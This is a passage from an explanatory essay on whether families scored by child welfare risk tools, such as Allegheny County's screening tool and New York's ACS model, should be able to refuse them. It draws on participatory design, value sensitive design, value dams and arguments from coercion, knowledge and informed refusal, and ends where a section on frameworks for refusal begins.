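# Can affected families decide whether a predictive tool should exist? Participatory design and the option to stop in AI safety evaluation

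## How a family risk score works, and what it means to ask whether it should exist

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses administrative records to score how likely a person or family is to experience a later event, such as the removal of a child from home. Public agencies use these models to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect, or which benefit claims to check for fraud. Agency staff see the scores, but affected people mostly do not. Affected people are those whose lives a system's outputs change, whether or not they use the system.

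When an agency consults affected people, it usually asks them how to improve the model. Some researchers have instead asked them whether the model should exist at all. The answer depends partly on facts about the model and partly on who has the standing to decide. AI developers face a similar problem when they test a new system and have to decide whether to go ahead with it.

Much of the argument concerns child protective services, the public agencies that investigate reports of child abuse or neglect and can seek to remove a child from their family. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, reported that by 2021 agencies in at least 11 American states were using predictive tools and those in at least 26 had considered them. Research has also focused on predicting risk. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues,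 2020) examined 50 publications on algorithms in American child welfare and found that 28 were about predicting future maltreatment, while 2 tried to match children with suitable foster parents.

### One call to the hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The ACLU researchers illustrate what it does with an invented family that has children aged 5, 10 and 15. In their example, someone worried about the 5-year-old phones the county's hotline.

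If the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, state law requires the county to investigate, and screeners do not use the score to decide. Less severe allegations are classed as general protective services, and the county may investigate or dismiss them. They made up 79 percent of referrals in 2017, according to figures in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

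Suppose this call is one of them. The call screener, the caseworker who handles incoming reports, checks the details with the caller and against official records, adds anyone else in the household, and looks up the names in the county's data warehouse. The warehouse links 21 sources, including publicly funded mental health, drug and alcohol services and jail bookings, according to the county's description quoted in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). A parent who pays a private therapist leaves no record of that kind, so critics see presence in the warehouse as partly a sign of poverty. The tool's creators reply that the extra records may be justifiable because they make the predictions more accurate.

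The screener then runs the tool. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' method report, describes how they built its second version. They started with 82,211 rows of past data, each describing one child on one report made between April 2010 and July 2014, and kept the 45,801 rows from reports that the county had investigated. Each row had 451 variables about the child, the family and the allegation, drawn from sources including child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. Each row also showed whether the child went into a court-ordered placement outside the home within two years, which was the outcome to be predicted. The developers fitted a LASSO regression, which gives each variable a weight and discards those that add little to the prediction, on about 70 percent of these rows. It kept 126 variables.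 They held back the remaining rows to check the result.

For a new call, the software fills in those variables for every child in the report, combines them according to their weights and estimates each child's probability of removal. It then converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each step on the scale covers five percent of the historical test records, so a 20 means that the child's estimated probability falls in the top five percent of those records. The score is therefore a rank, though it is easy to misread a 20 as near certainty. The ACLU researchers point out that fewer than half of the children with the highest score are later removed.

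In the invented family, the 5-year-old scores 5, the 10-year-old 10 and the 15-year-old 18. The screener sees one result for the household, based on the highest score. Under rules that Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) set out in a research summary, if that score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the screening software defaults to an investigation. If the highest score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is to dismiss the report. All other families get a number and no default. A call about the 5-year-old in this family therefore defaults to an investigation because of the 15-year-old's score. The county could have chosen to show the score of the child the caller was worried about instead.

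Supervisors can and do override the defaults. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the automatic flag to investigate in 61 percent of the cases that carried it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and similarly found that workers disregarded middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones, and seldom changed a decision to fit the number. Once the county decides to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the Allegheny score. The news agency AP reported that parents and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores either, so they can never be sure what part the tool played in their case.

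### What the score stands in for

Nobody has a reliable record of which children suffer abuse or neglect, and Vaithianathan and colleagues write that true maltreatment rates are very difficult, if not impossible, to determine. A model needs a recorded outcome, so the developers used removal by court order as a proxy. The county records removals, and the developers take them to go along with serious harm. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, also treats removal as an outcome that implies high risk of maltreatment.

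The tool's first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The developers dropped that proxy partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute with frequent calls about the same issue, and partly because reporting is the most racially disproportionate step in the process. Removal is closer to serious harm, but it is still a decision by an agency and a judge, so the training data count a neglected child whom the county never removed as a negative and a child whom a court removed by mistake as a positive. The developers acknowledge valid concerns about predicting the system's response instead of the underlying risk, and they compared scores with hospital records of injury to address them. The ACLU researchers raise another problem, which grows over time. The score influences who faces investigation, investigation can lead to removal, and the county measures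 the tool's accuracy against those removals.

The model also predicts outcomes over two years, while workers concentrate on whether a child is safe now. *AI Mismatches* (2025) uses this difference to illustrate how designers might look for harms before they develop anything. Allegheny County's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county would like to know that likelihood, but the model estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home.

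### Improving, deploying, existing

Complaints about the tool that sound alike can call for different remedies. ABC 17 News reported that ACLU researchers found a family's use of behavioural health services could add up to three points to a child's score. Someone who objects to this may want the developers to delete the behavioural health variables, in which case an improved version of the tool would satisfy them.

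The deployment question is whether a particular agency should use a particular model for a particular decision. The answer depends heavily on the baseline, which is what would happen without the tool, including the errors and biases of the people who now decide. Allegheny's screeners had no assessment tool before 2016, and by the county's account they sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases to investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Those figures rely on the tool's own measure of risk, so they can't establish whether the tool is any good, and the wider evidence on its effects is disputed. They do illustrate the kind of comparison a deployment decision needs. A county might reasonably decline a model that a neighbouring county with worse screening would be right to adopt.

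A more basic question is whether anyone should build a model that scores families for this purpose. A person can answer no and still accept that the model predicts well. If the model can learn only from the agency's past treatment of poor families, deleting a variable will not fix that problem. The model's purpose matters as much as its technique. Allegheny County also runs Hello Baby, which uses a predictive model to find families with newborns who might benefit most from support. A parent could consistently want that model and reject the hotline score.

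Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven online workshops with 35 people, most of whom were parents with experience of the child welfare system or people who worked in it. The researchers asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all, and what participants would want in their place. Earlier academic workshops had asked about specific design choices and were often run in partnership with an agency, while this study was independent of any agency.

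### When a stop is possible, and who can bring it about

Asking whether a tool should exist matters in practice only if the answer can be "no". A system has a stop option if, while people are considering or assessing it, there is a real possibility that it will not be built, will not be deployed or will be withdrawn.

The knowledge needed to decide whether a predictive tool should exist tends to arrive as the decision becomes harder to reverse. Stopping is easiest before the tool is built, because no one has yet paid for a model or reorganised an office around it, but people must then judge something they cannot inspect. In Allegheny this moment came around 2014, when the county invited proposals for improving decisions through predictive risk modelling, so the method had already been chosen. Between building and deployment, there is a model to examine. The county lists community engagement,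 validation and an ethical review among the steps before the 2016 launch, but by then it also had a contractor and a finished product. The evidence is best after deployment, when the tool has been used on real families, but its errors have already affected some of them and staff have grown used to it.

An evaluation can include the option to stop without specifying who may choose it. Power over the outcome comes in degrees: advice is the right to be heard, a veto is the ability to block the tool, and decision is the authority to approve or reject it. A panel of parents with a veto could keep a scoring tool out of the hotline, but it could not make the county spend the money on housing or childcare instead. Its refusal would leave the baseline in place, with any faults it has. A panel with the power of decision could also approve the tool, and would be accountable for doing so.

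Writers on planning have long distinguished between giving advice and having power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked eight forms of participation in American urban programmes by how much citizens could affect the result. Consultation is on the fourth rung, and she called it a sham when nothing else accompanies it, because officials may not take account of what they hear. On the fifth rung, citizens sit on committees and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens hold most of the seats or full managerial power only at the top of the ladder. In one of her examples, residents at a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, demanded to know why they had not been involved in drawing up a plan. The officials running the meeting asked for a show of hands on each component, starting with a health clinic.

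In its 2024 summary, Allegheny County reported objections from the seven online workshops held by Stapleton and colleagues, including that agencies should give the money to families and that affected families should have more say over how agencies use such tools. The county judged that the concerns did not appear justified. It planned to improve the tool through a training module, feedback for screeners who override the algorithm, a clearer display of scores and further evaluation. The county may have been right about the objections, but either way the participants could only give advice and had no power to decide whether the tool should exist.

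Participatory AI projects usually don't let participants decide whether AI should be used. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research projects that described their approach as participatory. Eight involved participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none allowed them to rule out AI as a solution. The sample may miss projects whose participants rejected AI at the outset, since these would rarely become papers about designing an AI system. But interviews with 12 of the researchers supported the finding, as they could often discuss with participants how an organisation would deploy AI but not whether it would.

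### The methods, and two disputes

Participatory design is a set of methods in which the people who will live or work with a technology take part in designing it. Scandinavian researchers developed it around the 1970s to give workers more power over the tools they used at work. Its workshops bring designers and non-experts together to propose and develop alternatives, which can in principle include building nothing.

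Practitioners of value sensitive design identify a technology's direct users and the people it affects indirectly, study what they care about, and use the findings to make technical choices, as *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) explains. The method includes the concept of a value dam, a feature that designers should avoid because some stakeholders, even if only a few, strongly object to it.

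Safety evaluation means testing an AI system's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards to inform a decision about training, release or use. The testers, usually specialists, look for dangerous abilities or failures under pressure. Their results can lead a developer to add protections, to delay or to stop.

The first dispute is over who may decide whether the tool should exist. Value sensitive design offers limited help, because in theory anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, and *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) observes that the method leaves the researcher to decide whose stake takes priority. That choice is especially hard in child welfare, where parents, caseworkers and children have different things to lose, and the children cannot legally decide for themselves. Some hold that the families being scored may refuse the scores. Others would build the tool if it improves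 on the baseline, and keep correcting it. Still others would leave the decision to elected bodies that have heard from the families first.

The other dispute is whether AI safety evaluation can include any of this. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) already drew on value sensitive design, including value dams, in a framework to help researchers decide about releasing conversational models. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, makes all "AI actors" jointly responsible for determining whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for a purpose, but joint responsibility provides no rule for when they disagree. A county can at least find the families whose cases come through its hotline, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know who the affected people are until long after testing ends.

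## How participatory and value sensitive design treat the choice not to build

Participatory design grew out of trade union work, and the unions mostly wanted a say over workplace computers rather than a ban on them. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist at the Norwegian Computing Center. Employers were bringing in planning and control systems that union members did not understand well enough to bargain over. The researchers first planned to study the systems and report to the union, but they soon switched to helping workers at several factories investigate the systems themselves and draw up demands. Nygaard came to define the project's results as the actions the union took because of it.

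The workers mainly gained procedural rights. Under technology agreements, employers had to tell workers about planned computer systems in plain language, and workers could elect a representative, the data shop steward, to deal with these systems. The Norwegian union confederation and the employers' federation signed a general agreement of this kind in 1975. Workers could object before the systems were installed, although management usually kept the final decision.

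Local unions had a similar experience in DEMOS, a Swedish project that began in 1975. At four workplaces, including a newspaper and a locomotive repair shop, they ran their own investigations alongside management's planning and then negotiated. Swedish law required employers to bargain before making major changes, but an employer could go ahead if the talks failed. The unions also found that they were mostly reacting to systems that vendors had designed for managers. UTOPIA, a project with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union that started in 1981, therefore set out to design better alternatives. Typographers and researchers worked out new tools for laying out newspaper pages, using cardboard and plywood mock-ups of equipment that did not yet exist.

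In 1983, the Danish computer scientist Finn Kensing set out three conditions for real participation. People need access to relevant information, the chance to take an independent position on the problems, and a part in the decisions. In a 1993 review of participatory design projects, Clement and Van den Besselaar added two more conditions, suitable methods and room for alternative technical or organisational arrangements.

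It is hard for people to reach an independent position on a system if all their information comes from whoever is proposing it, or if discussion starts with how it should be designed. The Scandinavian unions had their own researchers and could bargain collectively. A family reported to a child abuse hotline has neither advantage, and may worry that complaining will count against it. The 2022 child welfare workshops were independent of any agency, so they came close to meeting Kensing's second condition, but they gave participants no part in the decision.

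### From stakeholders to technical choices

In value sensitive design, designers take responsibility for finding out whom a technology affects. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) use "value" to mean whatever matters to people in their lives, especially morally. They describe three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat and combine as a project develops.

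In a conceptual investigation, designers work out who is affected and what the values at stake mean. For a hotline risk score, they would have to say what fairness is owed to a family that has been reported but not yet visited. In an empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys or observation to learn how people see those values. In a technical investigation, they examine how a design supports or hinders a value. They might ask, for example, what happens when screeners see one household result based on the highest-scoring child, but the caller was worried about a different child.

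In Allegheny, the call screeners are direct stakeholders because they use the system, and parents and children are indirect ones. One person can be both, such as a screener whose own family was once the subject of a report. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to list as many indirect groups as they can, then give priority to groups the system affects strongly, especially where a moral issue is involved, and to large groups it affects somewhat. Designers should also justify leaving a group out. On this advice, families would come near the top of the list for a child welfare model. Representatives or advocates should speak for the interests of people who cannot take part themselves, such as young children.

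Designers then distinguish the values a project is publicly committed to from their own and those of stakeholders. In UrbanSim, a simulation for planning land use and transport, the designers favoured protecting the environment, but the team had promised to treat other aims, such as economic development, even-handedly. It set up periodic design reviews to hold itself to that promise. In a county, the same exercise could show that officials want consistent screening while parents want fewer investigations. But a project's official values often come from its funding, and Allegheny had already specified predictive risk modelling in its request for proposals.

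One of the survey's 14 methods, the model of informed consent online, gives individuals something like a power to refuse. It requires disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement, without placing an undue burden on the person. Friedman and colleagues present it as a way for people to agree to technology that significantly affects their lives. Hotline scoring doesn't meet the disclosure requirement, since parents cannot find out their scores, and it doesn't meet the voluntariness requirement either. A child protection agency has a reason to resist individual consent, because a parent who was harming a child could withhold it. That objection doesn't apply to a collective decision by affected people about whether the agency should use scores at all.

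### What a value dam can block

Miller, Friedman, Jancke and Gill introduced value dams and flows in 2007, in a study of a system that employees of a large software company used to share code and answer one another's questions. Designers first remove the dams, which are options that some stakeholders strongly object to. They then favour the flows, which are the remaining options that a good share of people find appealing. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have treated an option as a dam when around 7 to 10 percent of stakeholders strongly object to it, and they call the right threshold an open research question.

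The options in the company study were mainly features and workplace policies. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) recommend asking about a specific feature and a specific value. For example, employees might rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that they would be less likely to trust an anonymous answer. The team also considered management policy, such as whether to credit contributors in their annual performance reviews. A strong objection could therefore lead to a new office rule instead of a change to the software.

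The same procedure can compare whole systems. Suppose a county asks 20 parents with experience of child protective services and 20 agency staff about four ways to support its call screeners. An option is rejected if at least four of the 40 people (10 percent) strongly object to it. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Strongly object | Find it appealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score using behavioural health records | 12 (30%) | 16 (40%) | Removed |
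| Risk score without those records | 6 (15%) | 18 (45%) | Removed |
| Structured checklist with no score | 2 (5%) | 24 (60%) | Kept and favoured |
| No new aid | 5 (12.5%) | 9 (22.5%) | Removed |

The technique rules out both scoring models, even though three times as many people like the second one as strongly object to it. If the county had listed only those two, it would have no options left. Friedman and colleagues give no rule for that case in their account of the technique. A design team could treat the empty list as a reason to stop, or it could draw up a third model.

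The last row raises a harder problem, because people can also strongly object to leaving things as they are. Staff who think that unaided screening misses children in danger can block the baseline, just as parents can block the score. Two more objections to the checklist would rule out all four options, yet the county would still have to screen calls. A dam can therefore justify a stop only if someone has already exempted the baseline from the test. There may be good reasons for that exemption, since a new system can add harms that nobody has yet seen, but they have to come from outside the technique.

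The percentages also depend on whom the county asks. If it surveyed 95 staff and 5 parents, and only the 5 parents strongly objected to the score, the objections would come to 5 percent and the county would keep the score. If it counted parents separately, 100 percent of them would object. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) notes more generally that it is difficult to select and weight a community's values fairly, and that one increasingly popular ranking technique relies on expert opinion.

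In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010) did apply dams to whole systems. Researchers had shown that a person with cheap home-made equipment could change the settings of one model of implanted defibrillator or make it deliver a large shock. Any protection had to keep strangers out without locking out emergency room staff. The team interviewed 13 patients with cardiac implants and showed them mock-ups of eight security systems, including a bracelet engraved with a password, a tattooed barcode, several electronic wristbands and a device that medical staff would hold close to the patient.

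Eleven patients gave usable ratings. Nobody disliked the device held by medical staff, but at least 18 percent disliked each of the other seven systems, so a 10 percent limit on dislikes would have removed all seven. However, only three patients liked the staff-held device. The researchers therefore put together a set of three systems, adding a wristband that 45 percent liked and 27 percent disliked, and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light, which 18 percent liked and 27 percent disliked. Nine of the eleven patients liked at least one of the three.

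This was a sensible way to relax the rule, because each patient could choose a system without imposing it on anyone else. One Jewish patient, for example, associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps and could choose something else. Families have no such choice about a hotline score, because the county uses the same tool for everyone. If some families object, the county must either stop using the tool for all families or keep using it on those who objected.

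A dam can also block a single function. In a study of phone software for parents of teenagers, Czeskis and colleagues used dams to identify data that the software should not collect, or should share only in an emergency. Blocking a function this way counts as a refusal, but it leaves the rest of the software in place.

A value dam can stop a whole system if whole systems are among the options. But the people running the study still draw up the options, choose the respondents, set the threshold and decide whether to relax it. The dam therefore gives affected people a veto only if someone outside the design team can enforce the result. Otherwise, they can only advise.

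### When the technology is already in the question

Critics say that value sensitive design starts from a technology someone has already chosen, so values can change its form but not whether it exists. Friedman and colleagues partly answer this by saying that a project can begin with a value, a policy or a setting as easily as with a technology. Their example is a project by Woelfer, Hendry and colleagues that began with homeless young people and their safety.

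The details of that project partly support the critics. As Friedman and Hendry recount, the researchers asked participants to write a story about how a cell phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. One young man rejected the premise. He wrote that phones don't keep people safe, because someone who calls the police about a crime might get beaten up later for snitching. In a follow-up study, some of the same researchers asked a similar group to build a prototype of a phone that might help. Participants could then revise their designs in response to stories from the first study, or explain why no change was needed. The method allowed for objections like the young man's, but the participants still produced phone designs.

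The pacemaker study has a similar limit. Ten of the 12 patients who gave a clear answer were not worried that someone might change their device's settings without permission, yet the researchers asked them to compare ways of preventing it. However, patients could decline to choose any of the eight systems, and seven of nine agreed that something should protect future devices. The researchers also had evidence of a danger that patients could hardly have discovered themselves. Starting from a technical problem can be justified when specialists know something that affected people do not, but the case is weaker in child welfare, where parents know a great deal about how investigations work.

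Value sensitive design leaves room for solutions other than technology. Designers are meant to consider laws, organisational practices and social norms along with the technical design, and a team that does so might conclude that a county needs more screeners or a different reporting law. But Friedman and Hendry also tell designers to work out where they have the "mandate, control, or power to intervene". A contractor hired to build a model rarely has the power to rewrite a reporting law, so it will tend to look for solutions in the model.

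Practitioners have recognised the weakness. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024) recounts calls to bring value sensitive design closer to participatory design to give participants a stronger voice in the results. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) included "Accounting for Power" among eight grand challenges for the field, drawn from a week-long workshop in 2016.

### Questions that can end a project

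Researchers who study how people use computers usually finish with advice for designers. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Baumer and Silberman argued that the field should value "the implication not to design" just as much. They were concerned with whether anyone should build a system at all, rather than which features to leave out. They proposed three questions, which they illustrated mostly with technology meant to help the environment.

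One question is whether a low-tech or non-technical approach would work equally well. A speaker at a conference had suggested using temperature sensors to map the warm and cool spots in a garden. Baumer and Silberman pointed out that gardeners have managed without sensors for hundreds of years, that sensors need maintenance and eventually disposal, and that a neighbour might offer better advice. Allegheny County usually compares its risk score with unaided screeners. To answer this question, it would need to compare the score with a low-tech alternative, such as a paper checklist, a second screener on difficult calls or more time for each call. If a checklist did as well, the county could get most of the benefit without linking so many records about its residents.

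Baumer and Silberman also ask whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve. In one of their examples, researchers designed a handheld device for taking notes in church, and worshippers feared that using it would disturb their "inner stillness". A test of how well the device stored notes would not have revealed this concern. A risk score may also do harm that measures of accuracy miss. For example, a parent who learned that using behavioural health services could raise a child's score might put off treatment. Someone would have to look for that effect among people who stayed away from services, who are the hardest to find in administrative records. The comparison should also include the harms the tool is meant to prevent, such as a child left in danger after a screener dismissed a call.

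Their last question is whether the technology solves the problem itself or only a version of it that a computer can handle. They cite eighteenth-century foresters who calculated the maximum sustainable yield of timber but left out birds, fungi and rotting wood, which led to poor soil and diseased trees. A carbon calculator has a milder form of this fault, because it can compare two cars but does little to encourage the user to consider a bicycle. The hotline tool clearly has the fault too, since it predicts court-ordered removal when the county wants to know about harm. It also ranks families for investigation without indicating that a family might need other help, such as with the rent.

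This last question is the easiest to answer against a risk score, but it is also the least decisive. Call screeners simplify too, since they act on a caller's account and whatever the records show, and they cannot observe future harm any better than the model can. A simplified measure counts against a tool only if the tool handles the simplification worse than people do, or if its score keeps them from noticing things they otherwise would. The other two questions already include a comparison with an alternative or with the existing situation, but this one needs that baseline added.

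Baumer and Silberman had built computer systems themselves and did not oppose building them. They recommended that researchers publish the designs they had abandoned, with reasons, and study what happens when someone takes a technology away. Both would help a county considering withdrawing a tool to learn from other agencies that had done without one. But they addressed their questions to researchers, designers and practitioners, so a developer could answer all three alone, in good faith, and in its own favour.

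In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) outlined a 90-minute session for a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They named risk prediction among the automated systems causing continuing harm to marginalised groups. They wanted guidelines to help engineers judge whether a task was morally acceptable and defend a refusal to their superiors. They also observed that engineers typically have no say because someone more senior decides, and they asked what happens after a moratorium ends.

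Half of the discussion was about when to refuse and half about how. The ACM conference programme listed 11 speakers for the session, from universities, research institutes and companies including Facebook, Google and OpenAI. Their biographies described them as researchers, engineers and advocates, and none as someone a risk model had scored. That is normal for an academic conference, and several speakers worked on the rights of vulnerable groups. But the debate about refusal was largely among professionals, whose reasons for declining to build something may differ from a parent's reasons for not wanting it.

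### Participation in AI projects, and an attempt to start earlier

Few AI projects have gone as far as the session's organisers hoped. None of the participatory projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants rule out AI. Judged by Kensing's conditions, these projects left participants out of the decision about whether to use it. The Scandinavian unions rarely had a right to stop a system either, but they could bargain over whether and how it was introduced, and the employer had to deal with them again the following year. Participation in a design workshop usually ends when the research grant does.

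*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) presents a structured set of questions for deciding whether, and under what conditions, a public agency should go ahead with a proposed AI system. The researchers designed the questions with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four public agencies and three advocacy groups in the United States. They had concluded that many failures of public sector AI begin with early choices, such as how an agency defines the problem, and that agencies had no systematic way to examine those choices.

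The questions fall into four groups. The first covers goals and intended use, and a county would have to say what its screeners are getting wrong and how a score would help. The second covers society and law, including who might be harmed and what the agency may lawfully do. The third covers data and modelling, where the use of removal as a proxy for harm would come up before anyone fitted a model to it. The fourth covers governance within the organisation, including whether the agency can maintain the system once it is running.

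This is a better time to ask than any in Allegheny's process. The guidebook also includes frontline workers in a conversation that managers and vendors might otherwise have alone. It can help an agency decide against a tool and record its reasons, but it cannot require the agency to invite the families the tool would score, or to accept their refusal if managers want to proceed.

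## The case that affected families may refuse the tool

Some researchers and parents' advocates think a public agency should not use a risk score if the families it would score reject it, even if the score predicts well. The agency could still investigate parents accused of hurting a child, but hotline staff would not use a score to choose which reports to investigate. The arguments for this view concern the agency's power to coerce, what families know, and what consent requires.

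### A say over coercive power

The argument from coercion has three premises:

1. A government that uses force against people owes them a say in how it does so.
2. Child protective services use force. They can investigate a family against its will and ask a court to take the children away.
3. A risk score is an instrument of that force, because staff use it to choose which families will face it.

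It follows that the agency owes families a say over the score. The premise about force is the easiest to support. In the workshops held by Stapleton and colleagues, one mother said that caseworkers had undressed her child and gone through her cabinets. Caseworkers also have a lot of discretion, which makes it more important what guides them. In *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, Samant, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) quote the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who warned in 2002 that vague definitions of neglect, unchecked discretion and a lack of training were a dangerous combination.

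An agency already exercises power over a family when it decides to watch them more closely, just as police do when they choose which streets to patrol. A score that informs this decision is part of how the agency uses that power, though agencies may deny it. New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS), for example, says that its algorithms need no public oversight because they only help staff to prioritise cases, according to Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*.

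A harder problem is that having a say in a decision doesn't give people a veto over it. Few people think that drivers may abolish speed cameras or that taxpayers may abolish audits. Citizens usually get their say by voting. Supporters of refusal can reply that voting protects people poorly when state coercion falls mostly on a minority. In New York, 82 percent of investigations in 2024 were of Black or Latino families, who make up 48 percent of the population, and poorer districts had higher investigation rates. Many voters can therefore support a tool without expecting it to score them. This is a good reason to give the families some special protection, but it doesn't establish that they should make the final decision.

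### Harms that records miss

The argument from knowledge starts from the premise that anyone deciding about a tool should consider the harm it would do. Some of that harm does not appear in administrative records, but the people who suffer it know about it. Officials who decide without them will therefore underestimate the harm.

One mother told the workshops that she had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and child protective services investigated her and removed her child. Another parent said that communities hide their struggles rather than ask for support. The Social Science Research Council's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* describes interviews with New York parents, some of whom had sought help with domestic violence or signs of postpartum depression without knowing that someone would report them to the child abuse hotline. These parents appear in the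 agency's data as reports of possible maltreatment, while parents who have learned to stay away from services may be missing from it, so a model could rate their families as safer.

People with experience of the system may also interpret the same record differently. One participant, who had been in foster care and now ran a private child welfare agency, said that six open cases meant the system had failed to help a family six times. A model that only counts cases can't distinguish a family with a dangerous parent from one that services failed to help.

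Most of these accounts are about the agency, though, and would be just as troubling if its screeners had no score. They count against the tool only if it makes matters worse, for example by giving staff another reason to investigate people who ask for help. Parents' knowledge is also incomplete, because they rarely learn what happened to a child in another family after a screener wrongly dismissed a call.

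The argument also seems to support a hearing rather than a veto, since officials could listen to families and then decide. Supporters of refusal can answer that officials tend to check what families tell them against the agency's own data, so a harm that the data do not record will look unproven. With a veto, families would not have to convince the agency first, but they could also block a tool because of a mistaken belief about it, and nobody could overrule them. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is poor.

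### Consent without the power to refuse

According to the argument from consent, a person's agreement or silence counts in a tool's favour only if that person could have refused. To refuse, people need to know about the tool and be protected from punishment for saying no. Families under investigation often lack both this knowledge and this protection, so an agency cannot treat their silence as acceptance.

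In *Informed Refusal* (2016), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin developed this idea from medicine and genetics. Doctors and researchers who seek informed consent give people information and ask for permission. Benjamin argues that this procedure implicitly links being informed with saying yes. She uses "informed refusal" to mean giving people the information while expecting that they may well decline.

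Benjamin's clearest case of a false choice comes from British immigration control. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began to test the DNA of some asylum seekers, along with chemical traces in their hair and nails, to find out whether people who said they had fled Somalia were really from Kenya. An official letter described the samples as voluntary, but the agency's protocol allowed caseworkers to treat a refusal as a reason to doubt the applicant's story, although not as a primary reason for rejecting the claim. Benjamin calls it coercive to offer a choice when one of the options is "automatically penalized".

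Refugee advocates and geneticists publicly criticized the project, and the geneticists pointed out that DNA cannot establish nationality. The asylum seekers risked deportation if they resisted. Benjamin calls the advocates' protests "secondhand refusals" and concludes that institutions should provide a way for people to refuse on their own terms, instead of leaving vulnerable individuals to challenge the state.

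Parents can face a similar choice. Defector describes Kiara Harris, a New York mother whom ACS contacted because of domestic violence. She agreed to supposedly voluntary services because she feared the agency might take her daughter if she refused. She had also hoped for diapers and other necessities. Instead, workers made frequent unannounced visits to her home and to her daughter's school and doctor. An agency that measured willingness by how many families accepted its services would count her as willing.

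Benjamin also explains why individual consent may not be enough. In 2010, researchers published the genomes of four Khoisan people from southern Africa. The participants had consented in writing or on video, and ethics boards had approved the study. Leaders of the San, one of the Khoisan peoples, still objected that the researchers had bypassed their councils. The findings concerned the whole community, so four individuals could not consent on its behalf. Similarly, the families whose data developers use to train a risk model cannot consent for the other families an agency scores with it. This is another reason to prefer collective refusal to individual consent.

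Benjamin does not regard resistance as good in itself. She observes that people can refuse only what someone has offered them, and that many marginalised people are offered nothing. Her point matters for tools that direct help to families. ACS says it uses one algorithm to find the families most likely to become homeless, so that it can prioritise them for 100 housing vouchers. If families rejected that algorithm, the agency would still have only 100 vouchers and would need another way to decide who gets them.

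### A tool that families had not heard of

New York's risk scores illustrate a more basic obstacle to refusal. In May 2025, The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* revealed how ACS scored families already involved with the agency. The model uses 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and whether a parent was abused as a child. Its developers drew on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child was severely harmed. The agency watches the highest-scoring families more closely, according to Marketplace's *Child welfare agency uses AI to scrutinize marginalized families* (2025), an interview with the reporter who broke the story.

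ACS had used predictive scores since 2018. In a summary of the investigation, Brooklyn Defender Services, whose lawyers represent parents, said the agency had not told parents, attorneys or even caseworkers about the scores. Nila Natarajan, a policy director there, said nothing in the case material her office received from the agency suggested that it used an algorithm.

Researchers could find out that the tool existed. City law requires agencies to disclose their algorithms every year, and in 2022 Stapleton and colleagues listed New York among the places using predictive models. But the disclosures contain little detail about the training data or how caseworkers use the results. Even a mother whom a caseworker visited every week had no way to know that the tool had scored her family.

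A parent who doesn't know about the tool can't refuse the score, correct it or ask a lawyer to challenge it. ACS also can't treat years without complaints from families as a sign that they accepted the tool. Concern that parents would change their behaviour to lower their scores might justify keeping some details private, but it is a weak reason to hide the tool's existence, partly because a mother can't change her age or her own childhood.

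Secrecy also prevents families from learning what the agency already knows about the tool's faults. The digital rights group EFF complained that it was unclear how many cases the developers had analysed. According to Defector, the agency's own technical audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which ACS attributed partly to real differences and partly to bias. Parents would need this kind of information to make an informed decision about whether to refuse the tool.

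### Four elements of a refusal

For families to have a way to refuse, someone has to design it. In *Data Refusal From Below*, Zong and Matias (2023) offer a framework for comparing methods of refusal from the standpoint of the people who refuse. It has four elements: autonomy, time, power and cost. Zong (2024) explains these elements through real cases in *Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis*.

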